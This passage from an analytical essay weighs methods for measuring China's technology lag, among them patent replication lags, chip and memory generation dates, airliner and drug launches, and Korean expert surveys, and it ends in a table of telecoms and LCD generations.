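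American inventors also repeat Chinese novelties quickly. The six-month lag therefore measures how fast ideas spread between the two countries, and China could have the same lag even if it were slightly ahead overall. Determining who leads also requires knowing how many of the novelties started in each country.

All these lags look shorter than they are because the data cover only 2019 to 2023 and miss any later repetition. Someone repeating a novelty published in January 2020 has almost four years to appear in the data, but less than one year if the novelty was published in January 2023.

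Suppose a region repeats half of all novelties after one year and the other half after four. The true average lag is 2.5 years. If novelties appear evenly over five years of data, the researcher will see the one-year repeats for novelties from the first four years, or 80% of them. The researcher will see the four-year repeats only for novelties from the first year, or 20%. The visible lags average (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 1.6 years.

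The next table assumes instead that an unrepeated novelty has the same chance of being repeated in any month:

| True average lag | Average lag visible in a five-year window |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.3 months |
| 12 months | 9.1 months |
| 24 months | 13.2 months |
| 48 months | 16.2 months |

Under this assumption, the observed average lag cannot exceed 20 months, however slow the region is. Bruegel's figure of 18 to 24 months for the EU is already around that limit, so the true European lag could be much longer. The Chinese figure for AI would need only a small correction, from six months to about seven. The correction would be larger if Chinese inventors repeat easy ideas immediately but take years to repeat hard ones, because most of the hard ones would then fall outside the window.

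The definition of a radical novelty adds to the bias. An idea counts only if at least five later patents repeat it. Ideas from 2022 or 2023 had little time to reach that number, so the sample for those years consists of ideas that spread unusually fast. A fairer method would take only novelties from 2019 and 2020, follow each for three years, and report what share each region had repeated by then. Novelties that nobody in the region had repeated would count as unfinished cases instead of being left out of the average.

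Even a corrected lag would be hard to interpret, because patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing. If a similar Chinese patent is published six months after an American one, its inventors probably filed it a year before they could have read the American document. They may have learned of the idea from a paper or a product, or had it independently. If the lag is instead measured from the American publication to the Chinese filing, six months would mean the Chinese patent was filed about two years after the American one.

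A firm also doesn't have to manufacture anything at competitive cost to hold a patent. Chinese firms can patent an idea similar to an American chip design within a year and still be unable to make the chip. In AI, patents leave out much of what developers keep secret.

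## Comparing the dates of product generations and first launches

Product dates are harder to inflate than patent counts, because a firm can't sell a chip that it can't make. They also give the lag directly in years. They work best in industries that advance in recognisable steps, such as chipmaking. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, began mass production with a 28-nanometre process in 2015. TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, had done so in 2011, so SMIC was four years behind in that generation.

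A researcher lists the product generations in order and records when the leader and the first Chinese firm reached each one. The difference between the two dates is the lag, which the researcher then tracks from one generation to the next. If no Chinese firm has reached a generation yet, the time since the leader reached it is only a minimum lag.

A follower's lag should be the time between the leader's first launch of a product generation and its own. SMIC reached 40 nm in 2011, three years after TSMC. At the end of 2014, 40 nm was still SMIC's best process in mass production, and TSMC had been using it for six years. SMIC moved to 28 nm in 2015, four years after TSMC. If the lag is measured from the leader's launch to the current date instead, a follower appears to fall another year behind every year and then gain several years at each launch, even if its pace never changes.

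Counting generations is less reliable than counting years because people disagree about which steps to count. Li and Lazonick write that SMIC fell from one or two generations behind in the early 2000s to nearly four in 2014. But by the mass-production dates in SMIC's prospectus, TSMC was only two steps ahead that year, at 20 nm.

### Announcement, shipment, volume and yield

A chipmaker usually announces a new process, ships the first chips, starts volume production and later reaches an acceptable yield, meaning that enough of the chips on each wafer work. These steps can be years apart. SMIC (2014) announced in December 2014 that it had made its first 28 nm phone processors for the American company Qualcomm. Mass production followed in 2015, but 28 nm still brought in only 8% of wafer revenue in 2017, according to SMIC (2018).

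By 2019 the share had fallen to 4%, and SMIC was losing money on these chips, partly because the world had too many 28 nm production lines. The figures come from *首次公开发行人民币普通股（A 股）股票并在科创板上市招股意向书* (2020), SMIC's prospectus for its Shanghai share listing. SMIC was about three years behind TSMC at 28 nm measured by first chips, and about four measured by mass production. If reaching a generation means making its chips at a profit, SMIC had still not reached 28 nm in 2019, eight years after TSMC started.

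A researcher can easily use a different milestone for each firm by accident. TSMC dates its 16 nm process to 2013, but that was "risk production", a trial run before the process is fully qualified. The prospectus puts TSMC's mass production in 2015. SMIC began volume production of its equivalent, 14 nm, in late 2019, so it lagged by four years. Counting from TSMC's risk production would wrongly give six.

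American sanctions have given Chinese firms a reason to keep quiet, so they can now announce a product after it goes on sale, or not at all. SMIC did not announce its 7 nm process. *SMIC's Next Generation Process* (Abt) describes how the analysis firm TechInsights found it by taking apart a bitcoin-mining chip. According to SemiWiki, memory modules with DDR5 chips from the Chinese company CXMT were on sale by late 2024, about a year before CXMT officially launched the chips.

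The start of volume production is probably the best default date to compare, since it excludes laboratory samples and most companies disclose it. Yield would be more informative, but chipmakers rarely publish it.

### Matching the specifications

The name of a chip process no longer describes the size of anything on the chip, so two processes with similar names may not be equivalent. Researchers have to compare measurements instead, and which measurement they choose can change the answer.

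SMIC's latest known process, N+3, is a good example. TechInsights identified it in December 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor of a new Huawei phone. Most of the figures below come from a later teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*.

| What is compared | SMIC's N+3 or the Kirin 9030 | Foreign match | Implied lag |
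|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the finest wires | 32.5 nm | About 36 nm in many parts of Intel's newest processors | None |
| Processor performance | Similar to older flagship phones | Flagships of about three years earlier | About 3 years |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million | Above TSMC's improved 7 nm process (108 million), below its 5 nm | 5 to 7 years |

The last row is inferred from TSMC's dates. TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018 and 5 nm in 2020, so it passed N+3's density between those years. TechInsights judged N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025).

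Wire spacing is the worst of these measures, because Intel's process fits in more transistors and uses far less power for the same work. The performance figure also makes the Kirin 9030's process look more advanced than it is, because a designer can get more speed out of an old process by letting the chip use more power, and the Kirin 9030 is much less efficient than its rivals. Density is the fairest basis for assigning a process to a generation, though a phone buyer would care more about battery life.

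Researchers also need to separate design from manufacturing. In 2020 TSMC was already shipping 5 nm phone chips designed by Huawei's subsidiary. American restrictions ended those deliveries later that year, and Huawei's next advanced phone chip, in 2023, came from SMIC's 7 nm line. Huawei had been level with the leaders in chip design, but the Chinese factories that replaced TSMC were several years behind.

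### Logic chips and the missing lithography machines

Logic chips carry out calculations, as opposed to storing data. The table uses volume production where possible.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 2008 | 2011 | 3 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | about 2021 (mining chip) or 2023 (phone chip) | 3 or 5 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | no evidence by July 2026 | at least 6 |
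| 3 nm | 2022 | no evidence by July 2026 | at least 4 |
| 2 nm | late 2025 | no evidence by July 2026 | at least 1 |

The 2021 date comes from TechInsights' estimate, in eeNews Europe's *SMIC process is 7nm says Tech Insights*, that SMIC took two years to get from 14 nm to 7 nm. TSMC took three years and Samsung five. The 2021 date is for a mining chip, which is easier to make than a phone processor because it repeats one small circuit many times. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* uses 2023, when SMIC's second 7 nm process entered mass production, and puts SMIC five years behind TSMC. The 2023 date seems better for comparison with TSMC's phone chips.

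The minimum lags in the last three rows get smaller only because TSMC reached those generations more recently, so they are not evidence that SMIC is catching up.

SMIC stayed three to five years behind through four generations and then stalled. The most obvious reason is lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nm, which can print much finer lines. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it export them to China.

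TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, then introduced EUV in an improved 7 nm process in 2019 and used it for 5 nm in 2020. SMIC could therefore follow the same route as far as 7 nm, but after that it had to keep using deep ultraviolet machines and draw the finest layers in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. SMIC's N+3 process relies on some Chinese tools and on equipment that the company bought before 2022, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

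But two other chipmakers stopped at about the same point without an export ban. In the table of competitors in SMIC's prospectus, Taiwan's UMC reaches 14 nm in 2017 and America's GlobalFoundries reaches 12 nm in 2018, and neither gets further. Each generation costs more than the last, and TSMC spent 21.1 billion yuan on research in 2019, compared with SMIC's 4.7 billion, so SMIC might have fallen further behind even with EUV machines. Unlike UMC and GlobalFoundries, though, SMIC had the Chinese state's backing and a customer, Huawei, that could not buy advanced chips elsewhere, so the lack of EUV machines probably explains most of its delay at 5 nm.

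Lithography can also be dated as a separate industry. Foreign firms have made chips with EUV since 2019. Chinese engineers are developing an EUV machine, but no Chinese firm is known to have made commercial chips with one, so the lag is at least seven years. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC's next process generation, N+4, could get close to the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV.

Multi-patterning makes chips more expensive, because every additional pass takes time and is another chance to misalign the pattern. Suppose that one firm uses EUV to process a wafer of 500 chips for $10,000, and that 80% of the chips work. Each working chip costs $25. If a second firm uses multi-patterning, which raises the cost of the wafer to $14,000 and cuts the yield to 40%, each working chip costs $70. (These figures are invented, but TechInsights does expect "significant yield challenges" for N+3.) A table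 of launch dates would not show that the second firm could sell only to customers who had no alternative, or with a subsidy, and would need twice as many wafers to supply the same number of chips.

### Memory chips

Chinese firms have done better in memory. CXMT, founded in 2016, makes DRAM, the fast working memory of a computer or phone. YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off.

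| Generation | First leading firm | Chinese firm | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 DRAM | 2013 | CXMT, 2019 | 6 |
| DDR5 DRAM | 2021 | CXMT, 2024 | 3 |
| HBM3 (stacked DRAM for AI chips) | 2022 | CXMT, planned for 2026 | at least 4 |
| 64-layer flash | 2017 | YMTC, 2019 | 2 |
| 232-layer flash | 2022 | YMTC, 2022 | under 1 |

CXMT's lag was half as long for DDR5 as for DDR4. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, likewise reports that China's gap with South Korea in DRAM has narrowed from about a decade to three years.

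DDR5 is a standard for how a memory chip communicates with the rest of the computer, and firms can meet it with very different manufacturing processes. The leaders make their DDR5 on 12 to 14 nm processes, while CXMT used 16 nm after skipping the previous process generation, according to SemiWiki. CXMT's largest DDR5 chip holds 24 gigabits, compared with 32 for the leaders' best. A researcher who compared launch dates for 32-gigabit chips, rather than for DDR5 as a whole, would not yet have a date for CXMT.

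A firm can launch a product only three years after the leaders and still be a small supplier. CXMT ranked fourth in the world in early 2026, with 7.6% of DRAM revenue, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. The top three, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, had held 93.4% in mid-2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's CXMT Takes Aim at Global Leaders With High-End DDR5 Memory Chips* (2025). CXMT does seem to make its DDR5 efficiently. TrendForce relays a report that 90% of the chips work.

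CXMT has since moved faster than expected. TechInsights had forecast that CXMT's fifth-generation process would produce samples in the second half of 2026, but on 20 September CXMT announced that mass production had begun. Ma (2026) reported the announcement in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. An announcement is weaker evidence than a teardown, and it leaves the yield unknown.

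CXMT has had more trouble with HBM3. Chen and Li, in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*, wrote that the company planned to start mass production in 2026 and had reportedly delivered samples to Huawei. Mujtaba, in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, then reported a delay, when competitors were already moving to HBM3E and HBM4. Counting the samples as a launch would therefore date China's entry into HBM3 too early.

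YMTC's lag in flash memory almost disappeared. Flash makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells instead of drawing finer lines, so EUV machines are much less important to them. The contrast with SMIC supports the view that lithography is what holds back Chinese logic chips, since both Chinese firms received large investments from the same state fund.

### The C919 and its imported engines

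The C919 is a single-aisle airliner from the Chinese state company COMAC, which began the project in 2008. It first flew in 2017 and entered commercial service in May 2023. Airbus's comparable A320 entered service in 1988, and the A320neo, a version with more efficient engines, in 2016. China's launch lag is therefore 35 years if measured from the A320 and seven if measured from the A320neo.

The shorter figure depends on foreign technology. The C919's fuel use is comparable with the A320neo's largely because the two planes use engines from the same family, made by a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. In 2025 the United States suspended exports of these engines to COMAC for several weeks. The rule for high-speed trains counts designs by Chinese-controlled firms, so it would include the C919's airframe but not its engine. China's own replacement engine is not yet in airline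 service, so its move from imitation to leadership in jet engines is still incomplete.

A launch lag can also be short because the leader has slowed down. Airbus and Boeing have both improved their old single-aisle designs instead of replacing them. Li and Lazonick argue that Boeing weakened itself by spending $43 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, and that this gave the C919 a better chance of breaking into the market.

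### New drugs

The launches discussed so far were all of products that already existed elsewhere. A country that has become a leader should also launch some products first. Medicines are a good way to check this because regulators record the date of every approval.

A first-in-class drug is the first approved drug to work through a particular biological mechanism, such as blocking a protein that tumours need to grow. Other firms usually follow with drugs that use the same mechanism. The delay for a class is the time from the first approval anywhere to the first approval of a drug that a Chinese company developed. Here it is for five well-known classes of cancer drug:

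| Mechanism | First drug | First drug from a Chinese company | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks EGFR | Gefitinib, 2002 | Icotinib, 2011 | 9 |
| Blocks BTK | Ibrutinib, 2013 | Zanubrutinib, 2019 | 6 |
| Blocks PD-1 | Nivolumab, 2014 | Toripalimab, 2018 | 4 |
| Blocks a mutant form of KRAS | Sotorasib, 2021 | Fulzerasib, 2024 | 3 |
| Blocks PD-1 and VEGF together | Ivonescimab, 2024 | Ivonescimab, 2024 | 0 |

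The delay falls steadily, and in the last class the Chinese drug was first. Part of this pattern could be an illusion, as with the replication lags for patents. A class that began in 2021 can't show a nine-year delay before 2030, and classes without a Chinese drug are missing from the table. But these limits can't explain the fall from nine years to four, because a Chinese PD-1 drug could have arrived as late as 2026 and still been in the table.

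China's share of first-in-class drugs is hard to measure because the country that approves a drug first may not be where it was invented. In 2018, China became the first country to approve roxadustat, a new type of anaemia drug, but the American company FibroGen had discovered it. A Chinese company developed the diabetes drug dorzagliatin, which China approved in 2022, but had licensed the compound from the Swiss firm Roche. China would get credit for both drugs in a count by place of first approval, only dorzagliatin in a count by developer, and neither in a count by discoverer.

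Counting drugs still in trials gives an earlier signal, but most of them will fail, and some "first-in-class" candidates will reach the market after a competitor's drug.

Licensing deals are another early signal. In December 2022 the American company Summit agreed to pay $500 million upfront for rights to ivonescimab outside China, more than a year before any regulator approved it. A foreign firm's decision to risk its own money on a Chinese drug is more convincing evidence than a domestic patent. Upfront payments are the better measure of China's share of such deals, since the headline values include later payments that depend on success. Even by that measure, a high share would show that Chinese firms are good at finding promising drugs, but not necessarily at running large international trials or selling the product, which the buyers often do.

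### Reliability and different technical paths

Launch dates don't measure reliability, which becomes clear only after years of use. Airlines need to know how often a C919 will be out of service, and they can't learn that from the date it entered service. In November 2025, about a year after consumers could buy CXMT's DDR5 chips, the company was still working with the Chinese internet company ByteDance to validate them for servers. A later milestone, such as the first repeat order from a demanding foreign customer, would reflect some of this reliability.

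The method also assumes that the follower moves through the same product generations as the leader, but Chinese chipmakers now have strong reasons not to. *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) reports that Huawei's next phone processor uses a design called LogicFolding, which greatly shortens the distance signals travel inside the chip. The design could make a chip faster without moving it to a new generation in the table.

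A Chinese start-up has opened a pilot line for chips made from two-dimensional materials, which are only a few atoms thick. Jiang (2026) reported in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* that the company aims to make chips "equivalent" to 5 nm by 2029 without EUV. If it succeeds, subtracting TSMC's date of 2020 would give a lag of nine years. That figure would be correct for density or speed, whichever the company means by "equivalent", but TSMC might itself lack a comparable two-dimensional chip by then.

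## Asking experts how many years behind China is

Experts can estimate a lag for any technology, whereas launch dates give one only for products that both sides have made. South Korea's science ministry asks experts for such estimates every two years. Its latest assessment compares South Korea, China, Japan, the European Union and the United States in 136 technologies across 11 fields, from construction to space. Analysts count each country's papers and patents, and a panel of experts gives an opinion. The ministry sets the United States, the overall leader, at 100% and gives each of the others a percentage and a number of years behind.

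The expert survey uses the Delphi method, in which organisers repeat a questionnaire so that experts can revise their answers and move towards agreement. 이, 홍 and 김 (2014) write that the method stops a few authorities from dominating, but that getting experts to participate actively is hard. The method also hides how far apart the experts' first answers were.

| Year | Technologies | China's score | China's lag in years | South Korea's lag in years | Improvement rate implied by China's figures |
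|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 120 | 76.0% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.2% a year |
| 2020 | 120 | 80.0% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.8% a year |
| 2022 | 136 | 82.6% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.4% a year |
| 2024 | 136 | 86.8% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.7% a year |

The first two rows come from Kim's *Korean Technology Level, 3.3 Years Behind the US... Similar Level to China*, and the last comes from The Star's *China extends tech lead over South Korea and surpasses Japan*.

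Press reports disagree about China's score for 2022. Sun and Choi's *China surpasses South Korea in tech and science gains* gives 86.2%, but the correct figure is almost certainly 82.6%, and someone probably swapped two digits. Asia Business Daily's *The US Leads in Technology Level*, which reported the ministry's announcement, says that China rose by 2.6 percentage points, and its 2020 score was 80.0%. The formula for converting scores into years is also more consistent with 82.6%. With that score and a lag of 3.0 years, China's figures imply an improvement rate of 6.4% a year, the same as South Korea's, while 86.2% would imply 5.0%. Using 86.2% would also shrink China's gain over the next two years from 4.2 points to 0.6.

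The most striking change was in rechargeable batteries. South Korea ranked first in 2022, 0.9 years ahead of China, but by 2024 China ranked first and led South Korea by 0.2 years, according to Chinascope's *South Korea Falls Further Behind China in Core Technology Race*. For both estimates to be right, China would have had to make about three years' worth of Korean progress in two years, which is fast but not impossible.

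### Extrapolating to the year when China draws level

China's lag behind the United States fell from 3.3 years in 2020 to 2.1 years in 2024, or by 0.3 years per year. At that pace, China would draw level in seven years, in 2031. Between 2022 and 2024 the lag fell by 0.45 years per year, and at that pace China would draw level in late 2028 (2.1 ÷ 0.45 is about 4.7 years).

Neither date is a sound forecast. The same calculation in 2022 would have given a pace of only 0.15 years per year and a date of 2042, so one new assessment moved the date by more than a decade. Some of the earlier change may not have been progress, because the ministry changed its list of technologies between 2020 and 2022. It blamed the new list for lower Korean scores in two of the 11 fields, and the list could have affected China's scores too.

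A straight line also assumes that the last year of lag is as easy to remove as the first. No trend line drawn in 2021 would have predicted that SMIC would stall after 7 nm. The average lag may not match the lag in any real technology, either. If China were level in half of the 136 technologies and 4.2 years behind in the rest, its average lag would be 2.1 years, and "level in 2031" would be too late for the first half and possibly much too early for the second.

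### A growth curve for Korean trains

Some researchers fit a curve that flattens near the top instead of a straight line. Kim and Kim (2023) did this for South Korea's trains in *Technology Gap Prediction and Technology Catchup Strategy for High-Speed Rail Vehicles*. They were puzzled that successive assessments put those trains four to five years behind the world's best, because they reasoned that a gap of that size in 2010 should have closed by 2015. But the gap would have stayed the same if South Korea was only keeping pace with the leader, like the second follower in the invented industry.

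They used a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped and has a fixed ceiling, here the leader's level of 100:

score = 100 × exp(−β × exp(−α × year))

The fitted value of α was about 0.086, which means the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured as the logarithm of 100 ÷ score, shrinks by about 8% a year and halves roughly every eight years. South Korea scored 79.9% in 2016. On the fitted curve, it reaches 90% in 2025, 95% in 2033 and 100% in 2088, so the study's estimate is 17 years from 2016 to reach 95% of the leader's level and 72 years to match it.

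The 72-year figure results from rounding. A Gompertz curve never reaches its upper limit, and 2088 is the first year in which this one rounds to 100.0%. The score would reach 100% in 2061 if rounded to a whole number, and in about 2114 if rounded to two decimal places.

The 17-year figure is more meaningful, but it is based on thin data. The assessments took place every two years, so Kim and Kim estimated the scores for 2011, 2013 and 2015 themselves. They also replaced the 2012 score of 80.0% with 73.8% because the later scores were lower. The curve accounts for 97% of the variation in the resulting seven points, which is unsurprising because four of them are estimates or corrections. The same type of curve accounts for only 53% of the variation when fitted to the original scores for 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016, and it takes about 20 years to reach 95%.

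The lags in years were even less stable than the scores. From 2014 to 2016 the trains' score rose by 3.2 points, yet their lag grew from 4.4 years to 5.2. A different assessment, of trains with motors spread along their length, put South Korea 8.7 years behind in 2008 and 3.7 years behind in 2010.

The same curve fitted to China's four overall scores shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of method:

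| Method | China level with the United States |
|---|---|
| Lag in years, 2020–2022 pace | 2042 |
| Lag in years, 2020–2024 pace | 2031 |
| Lag in years, 2022–2024 pace | late 2028 |
| Score, 2022–2024 pace | 2030 |
| Gompertz curve, all four scores | 95% in about 2034, 100.0% in the late 2070s |

The curve also can't describe a follower that overtakes the leader, as China did in batteries, because the curve's ceiling is the leader's level.

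### What experts mean by a year

A second Korean survey, run by KEIT, a state agency that helps plan industrial research, explicitly asks experts how long a country needs to reach the leader's current level (*2023년 산업기술수준조사 결과보고서*, 2024). The answer is therefore a forward-looking lag. Kim and Kim describe the gap in assessments like the ministry's in the same way. If they are right, "2.1 years behind" means China would reach the American level of 2024 in 2026 or early 2027.

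The question leaves experts to choose their own assumptions. An expert who assumes Chinese chipmakers can buy foreign machines will give a much lower number than one who assumes they must first build their own.

The ministry's estimates of how many years countries lag may also be partly calculated. Kim and Kim report that Korean assessors have fitted the experts' answers for all five countries to a single growth curve, assuming that every country follows the same path. This would explain why the Chinese and Korean figures imply nearly identical improvement rates, and would mean that the lags provide little information beyond the percentages.

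### How the second survey differs

KEIT's results for 2025 come from 서 (2026), in *韓·中 기술 격차 5.0%p→1.1%p⋯중국 ‘턱밑 추격’*, a Korean newspaper article based on the agency's report.

| Assessment | China's score | China's lag in years | South Korea's score | South Korea's lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, 2022 | 82.6% | 3.0 | 81.5% | 3.2 |
| KEIT, 2023 | 83.0% | 1.2 | 88.0% | 0.9 |
| Ministry, 2024 | 86.8% | 2.1 | 82.8% | 2.8 |
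| KEIT, 2025 | 89.1% | 1.19 | 90.2% | 1.17 |

The two sources roughly agree on China's percentage, but KEIT's lags are about half as long as the ministry's. They also disagree about whether China or South Korea is ahead. These differences arise partly because the ministry includes space and defence, where South Korea is weak, while KEIT looks only at industrial technologies.

KEIT's own trend is harder to explain, because China's score rose 6.1 points in two years while its lag barely changed. If these trends continued, China would draw level in under four years judging by the score, but in about 240 years judging by the lag, or never, since the 2023 lag is rounded and may not have fallen at all. Both results could be right if the experts now expect China to improve more slowly, which by the formula for forward-looking lags would mean 9.7% a year instead of 15.5%. A simpler explanation is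 that most people find it hard to express the same judgement consistently in percentages and in years.

The 2023 survey also listed the leading country in each of 281 narrow subfields, and China led in none. South Korea was listed as the leader even in LCD panels. This is partly because the survey allowed only one leader per subfield, so a country that came a close second in all of them would also score zero. Still, a measure that shows China leading nowhere in 2023 would be a poor way to date when Chinese industries took the lead.

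### Small panels and Korean viewpoints

The ministry's panel had 1,306 experts in 2022 (张, 2024, *韩国公布数据:11个国家重点科技领域发展水平首次被中国赶超*) and 1,180 in 2024. If each expert judged one of the 136 technologies, each technology had only about nine judges. In a group of nine, one member who answers ten years instead of two raises the average by 0.9 years. Such errors mostly cancel out over all 136 technologies, but they make the result for any one technology less reliable.

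Memory chips are a good example. The Korea Times (2025) reported a survey of just 39 Korean experts that scored China at 94.1% and South Korea at 90.9%, reversing the result of 2022. In October, 이데일리's *메모리 반도체 중국 추격 거세…AI 반도체는 한국 앞질렀다* (2026) reported that both countries were at 95% of the American level, with China 0.5 years behind and South Korea 0.6. Half a year is much shorter than CXMT's three-year delay in launching DDR5. This may be partly because the 39 experts also considered a newer type of memory, based on electrical resistance. Other observers are far less impressed by Chinese chips. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *Did Chinese Semiconductors Surpass Korea?* continues "At Least 10 Years Behind".

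China's lead in batteries looks more secure, but it can still be disputed. Asia Business Daily's *China to Overtake South Korea in All Top 10 Key Industries* describes a survey in which companies also put China ahead in batteries, by 8.4%. However, the companies were judging competitiveness, which includes price, and batteries are not among the eight fields in which KEIT put China ahead of South Korea in 2025.

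All these panels are Korean, and they could be biased in either direction. National pride would raise South Korea's score, but a wide gap helps justify research funding, which could lead experts to lower it. In KEIT's 2023 survey, 47.6% of the experts named more research investment as the way to close the gap, up from 30.8% in 2019, Asia Business Daily reported.

The best test would be to have experts from several countries judge the same technologies. *Comparison between the results of international technology level evaluation* (2012), by the Japanese government research centre CRDS, came close by comparing CRDS's ratings with KEIT's. In robot manipulation, KEIT's Korean experts put the United States first, with Japan at 98.1%. The Japanese experts gave their own country's industry an A and America's a B. CRDS attributed such differences mainly to its own academic outlook and KEIT's industrial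 one, but national preference would explain the difference in robot manipulation just as well.

The comparison also shows how far expert opinion can differ from patent evidence. In the same field, KEIT's experts gave South Korea a score 20 points above its patent score. Favouritism towards their own country does not seem to explain this, because they put Europe 46 points above its patent score. The ministry combines both kinds of evidence, so changing their weights could move a country's score more than several years of real progress would.

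### Averages that hide single fields

In 2020 South Korea was 3.3 years behind the United States on average, but the lag ranged from 1.9 years in information technology to 8.6 in space, aviation and marine technology. China's average also conceals differences between technologies. In 2024 China was 1.4 years behind in the 50 technologies that South Korea considers strategic. If all 136 technologies count equally toward the average, it must have been about 2.5 years behind in the other 86.

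Narrower surveys have the same problem. *우리나라 및 주요국 인공지능(AI) 기술수준의 최근 변화 추이* (봉, 2024) reports a third Korean survey, in which experts put China at 92.5% of the American level in AI in 2022. They estimated that China was 0.3 years behind in one branch of AI, 0.9 in another and 1.3 in a third. The 0.3-year lag was unchanged from 2019, so the experts saw no catching up in those three years even in the branch where China was closest.

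## Comparing catch-up times across industries, including unfinished ones

An average over 136 technologies can't show how long any one industry took to catch up. Among the industries dated so far, Chinese firms took about 14 years to match the world's best product in high-speed trains and 37 in solar cells. They have also succeeded in lithium batteries, electric cars, telecoms equipment and flat displays. In combustion-engine cars and jet engines, China started long ago and has still not taken the lead.

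Catch-up time starts, as before, when Chinese engineers or a Chinese-controlled firm first make the product. It can end at the largest market share, parity with the best product or a first launch.

### Lithium-ion batteries

Sony put the first lithium-ion battery on sale in 1991. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed China's first by 1995, according to China Daily's *Pioneer laid foundation for China's battery brilliance*. Asia Business Daily's *Suddenly Appeared 'China's Battery Kings'* dates China's entry to the founding of BYD, originally a maker of phone batteries, in the same year. Either event puts China's start in 1995, although the Academy team had made a solid-state lithium battery as early as 1988.

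Progress was slow at first. Japanese firms had 93% of the world market around 2000, and a few years later only two Chinese companies made electric vehicle batteries, according to QOSHE's *How China won the world's EV battery race* (2025). CATL, now the world's largest battery maker, was then a department of ATL, a Japanese-owned company. ATL had started in 1999 with no technology of its own and acquired a patent from Bell Laboratories, according to IMD's *CATL*.

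Japanese and Korean firms still led the lithium-ion battery industry in 2010, and Samsung passed Panasonic to become the largest producer in 2011 (IEA, *The rise of lithium-ion batteries*, 2026). In car batteries, CATL had overtaken South Korea's LG Chem by the end of 2016 (Fortune, 2016) and passed Panasonic in 2017 (InsideEVs). China as a whole may have taken the lead earlier, because it had 217 battery makers in 2016. Measured by market share, catching up therefore took at most 22 years.

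CATL took first place in a protected market. From 2015 to 2019 the Chinese government subsidised electric vehicles only if their batteries came from approved suppliers, all of them Chinese. Outside China, Chinese makers took the lead much later, if they have taken it at all. According to Asia Business Daily's *CATL Approaches 30% Market Share Outside China*, CATL had nearly 30% of the market outside China from January to November 2025, and the three big Korean makers together had 37.2%, down 6.8 percentage points from a year earlier. CATL was the largest single supplier, but whether China had passed South Korea depends on how much the smaller Chinese makers sold.

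The best available date for product parity is 2024, when the South Korean science ministry's experts ranked China above South Korea, which gives a catch-up time of 29 years. A later survey by the Korean institute KIET also put China ahead, according to Asia Business Daily's *KIET*, but KEIT's 2025 assessment did not. Using first launch as the measure gives a similar date. CATL unveiled a battery that uses sodium instead of lithium in July 2021, and the first cars with Chinese sodium batteries reached customers around the start of 2024.

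### Electric cars

China's government has promoted electric vehicles as an industry since 2001. In December 2008 BYD began selling the F3DM, the first mass-produced plug-in hybrid. If leadership is measured by first launch, China led the world in the year it entered the market. But BYD sold only a few dozen in the first year. ITIF's condition that a new product must also win market share would rightly exclude the F3DM.

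The date when China gained the largest share in electric cars depends on whether plug-in hybrids count and whether the measure is the country's production or one company's sales. Factories in China have made more electric cars than those of any other country since about 2015. *China's BYD Overtakes Tesla to Become World's Top Pure EV Seller* (Dou, 2026) reports that BYD has been the largest seller for four straight years if plug-in hybrids count. BYD passed Tesla in purely electric cars only in 2025, when it sold about 2.26 million (Fortune, 2026) against Tesla's 1.64 million (Oelofse, 2026, *China's BYD overtakes Tesla as world's top EV seller*). Counting from 2008, these dates give catch-up times of 7, 14 and 17 years.

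The gap between the share of cars made in China and the share made by Chinese companies is narrower for electric cars than it was for older cars. Factories in China made nearly 75% of the world's electric cars in 2025, according to IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), and Chinese carmakers supplied 60% of those sold worldwide, according to IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026). Chinese brands also made four in five of the Chinese-built electric cars sold abroad in 2025, up from less than two in five in 2021.

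A reasonable date for product parity is 2023, 15 years after the F3DM. The most telling event was Volkswagen's deal that year to buy about 5% of the Chinese start-up XPeng and build cars for the Chinese market with XPeng's technology. Forty years earlier, technology had moved in the opposite direction. A foreign leader had little reason to pay for a Chinese design unless it was at least as good as its own.

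Fifteen years understates the catch-up time, because BYD had already been making batteries for 13 years when it launched the car. Counting from the government's programme in 2001 gives 22 years.

### Telecoms equipment and flat displays

Telecoms and liquid-crystal displays (LCDs) both advance in clear product generations, so launch dates show the catch-up well. Telecoms generations are standards for mobile networks, while LCD generations are sizes of the glass sheet that a factory processes. A larger sheet yields more television panels at once, which makes each panel cheaper but doesn't make its picture sharper.

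| Generation | First anywhere | First from a Chinese firm | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2G networks (GSM) | 1991 | Huawei, 1997 | 6 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | Huawei, 2003 | 2 |
| 4G networks (LTE) | 2009 | Huawei, 2009 | 0 |
| Generation 5 glass | 2002 | BOE, 2005 | 3 |
| Generation 6 glass | 2004 | BOE, 2010 | 6 |
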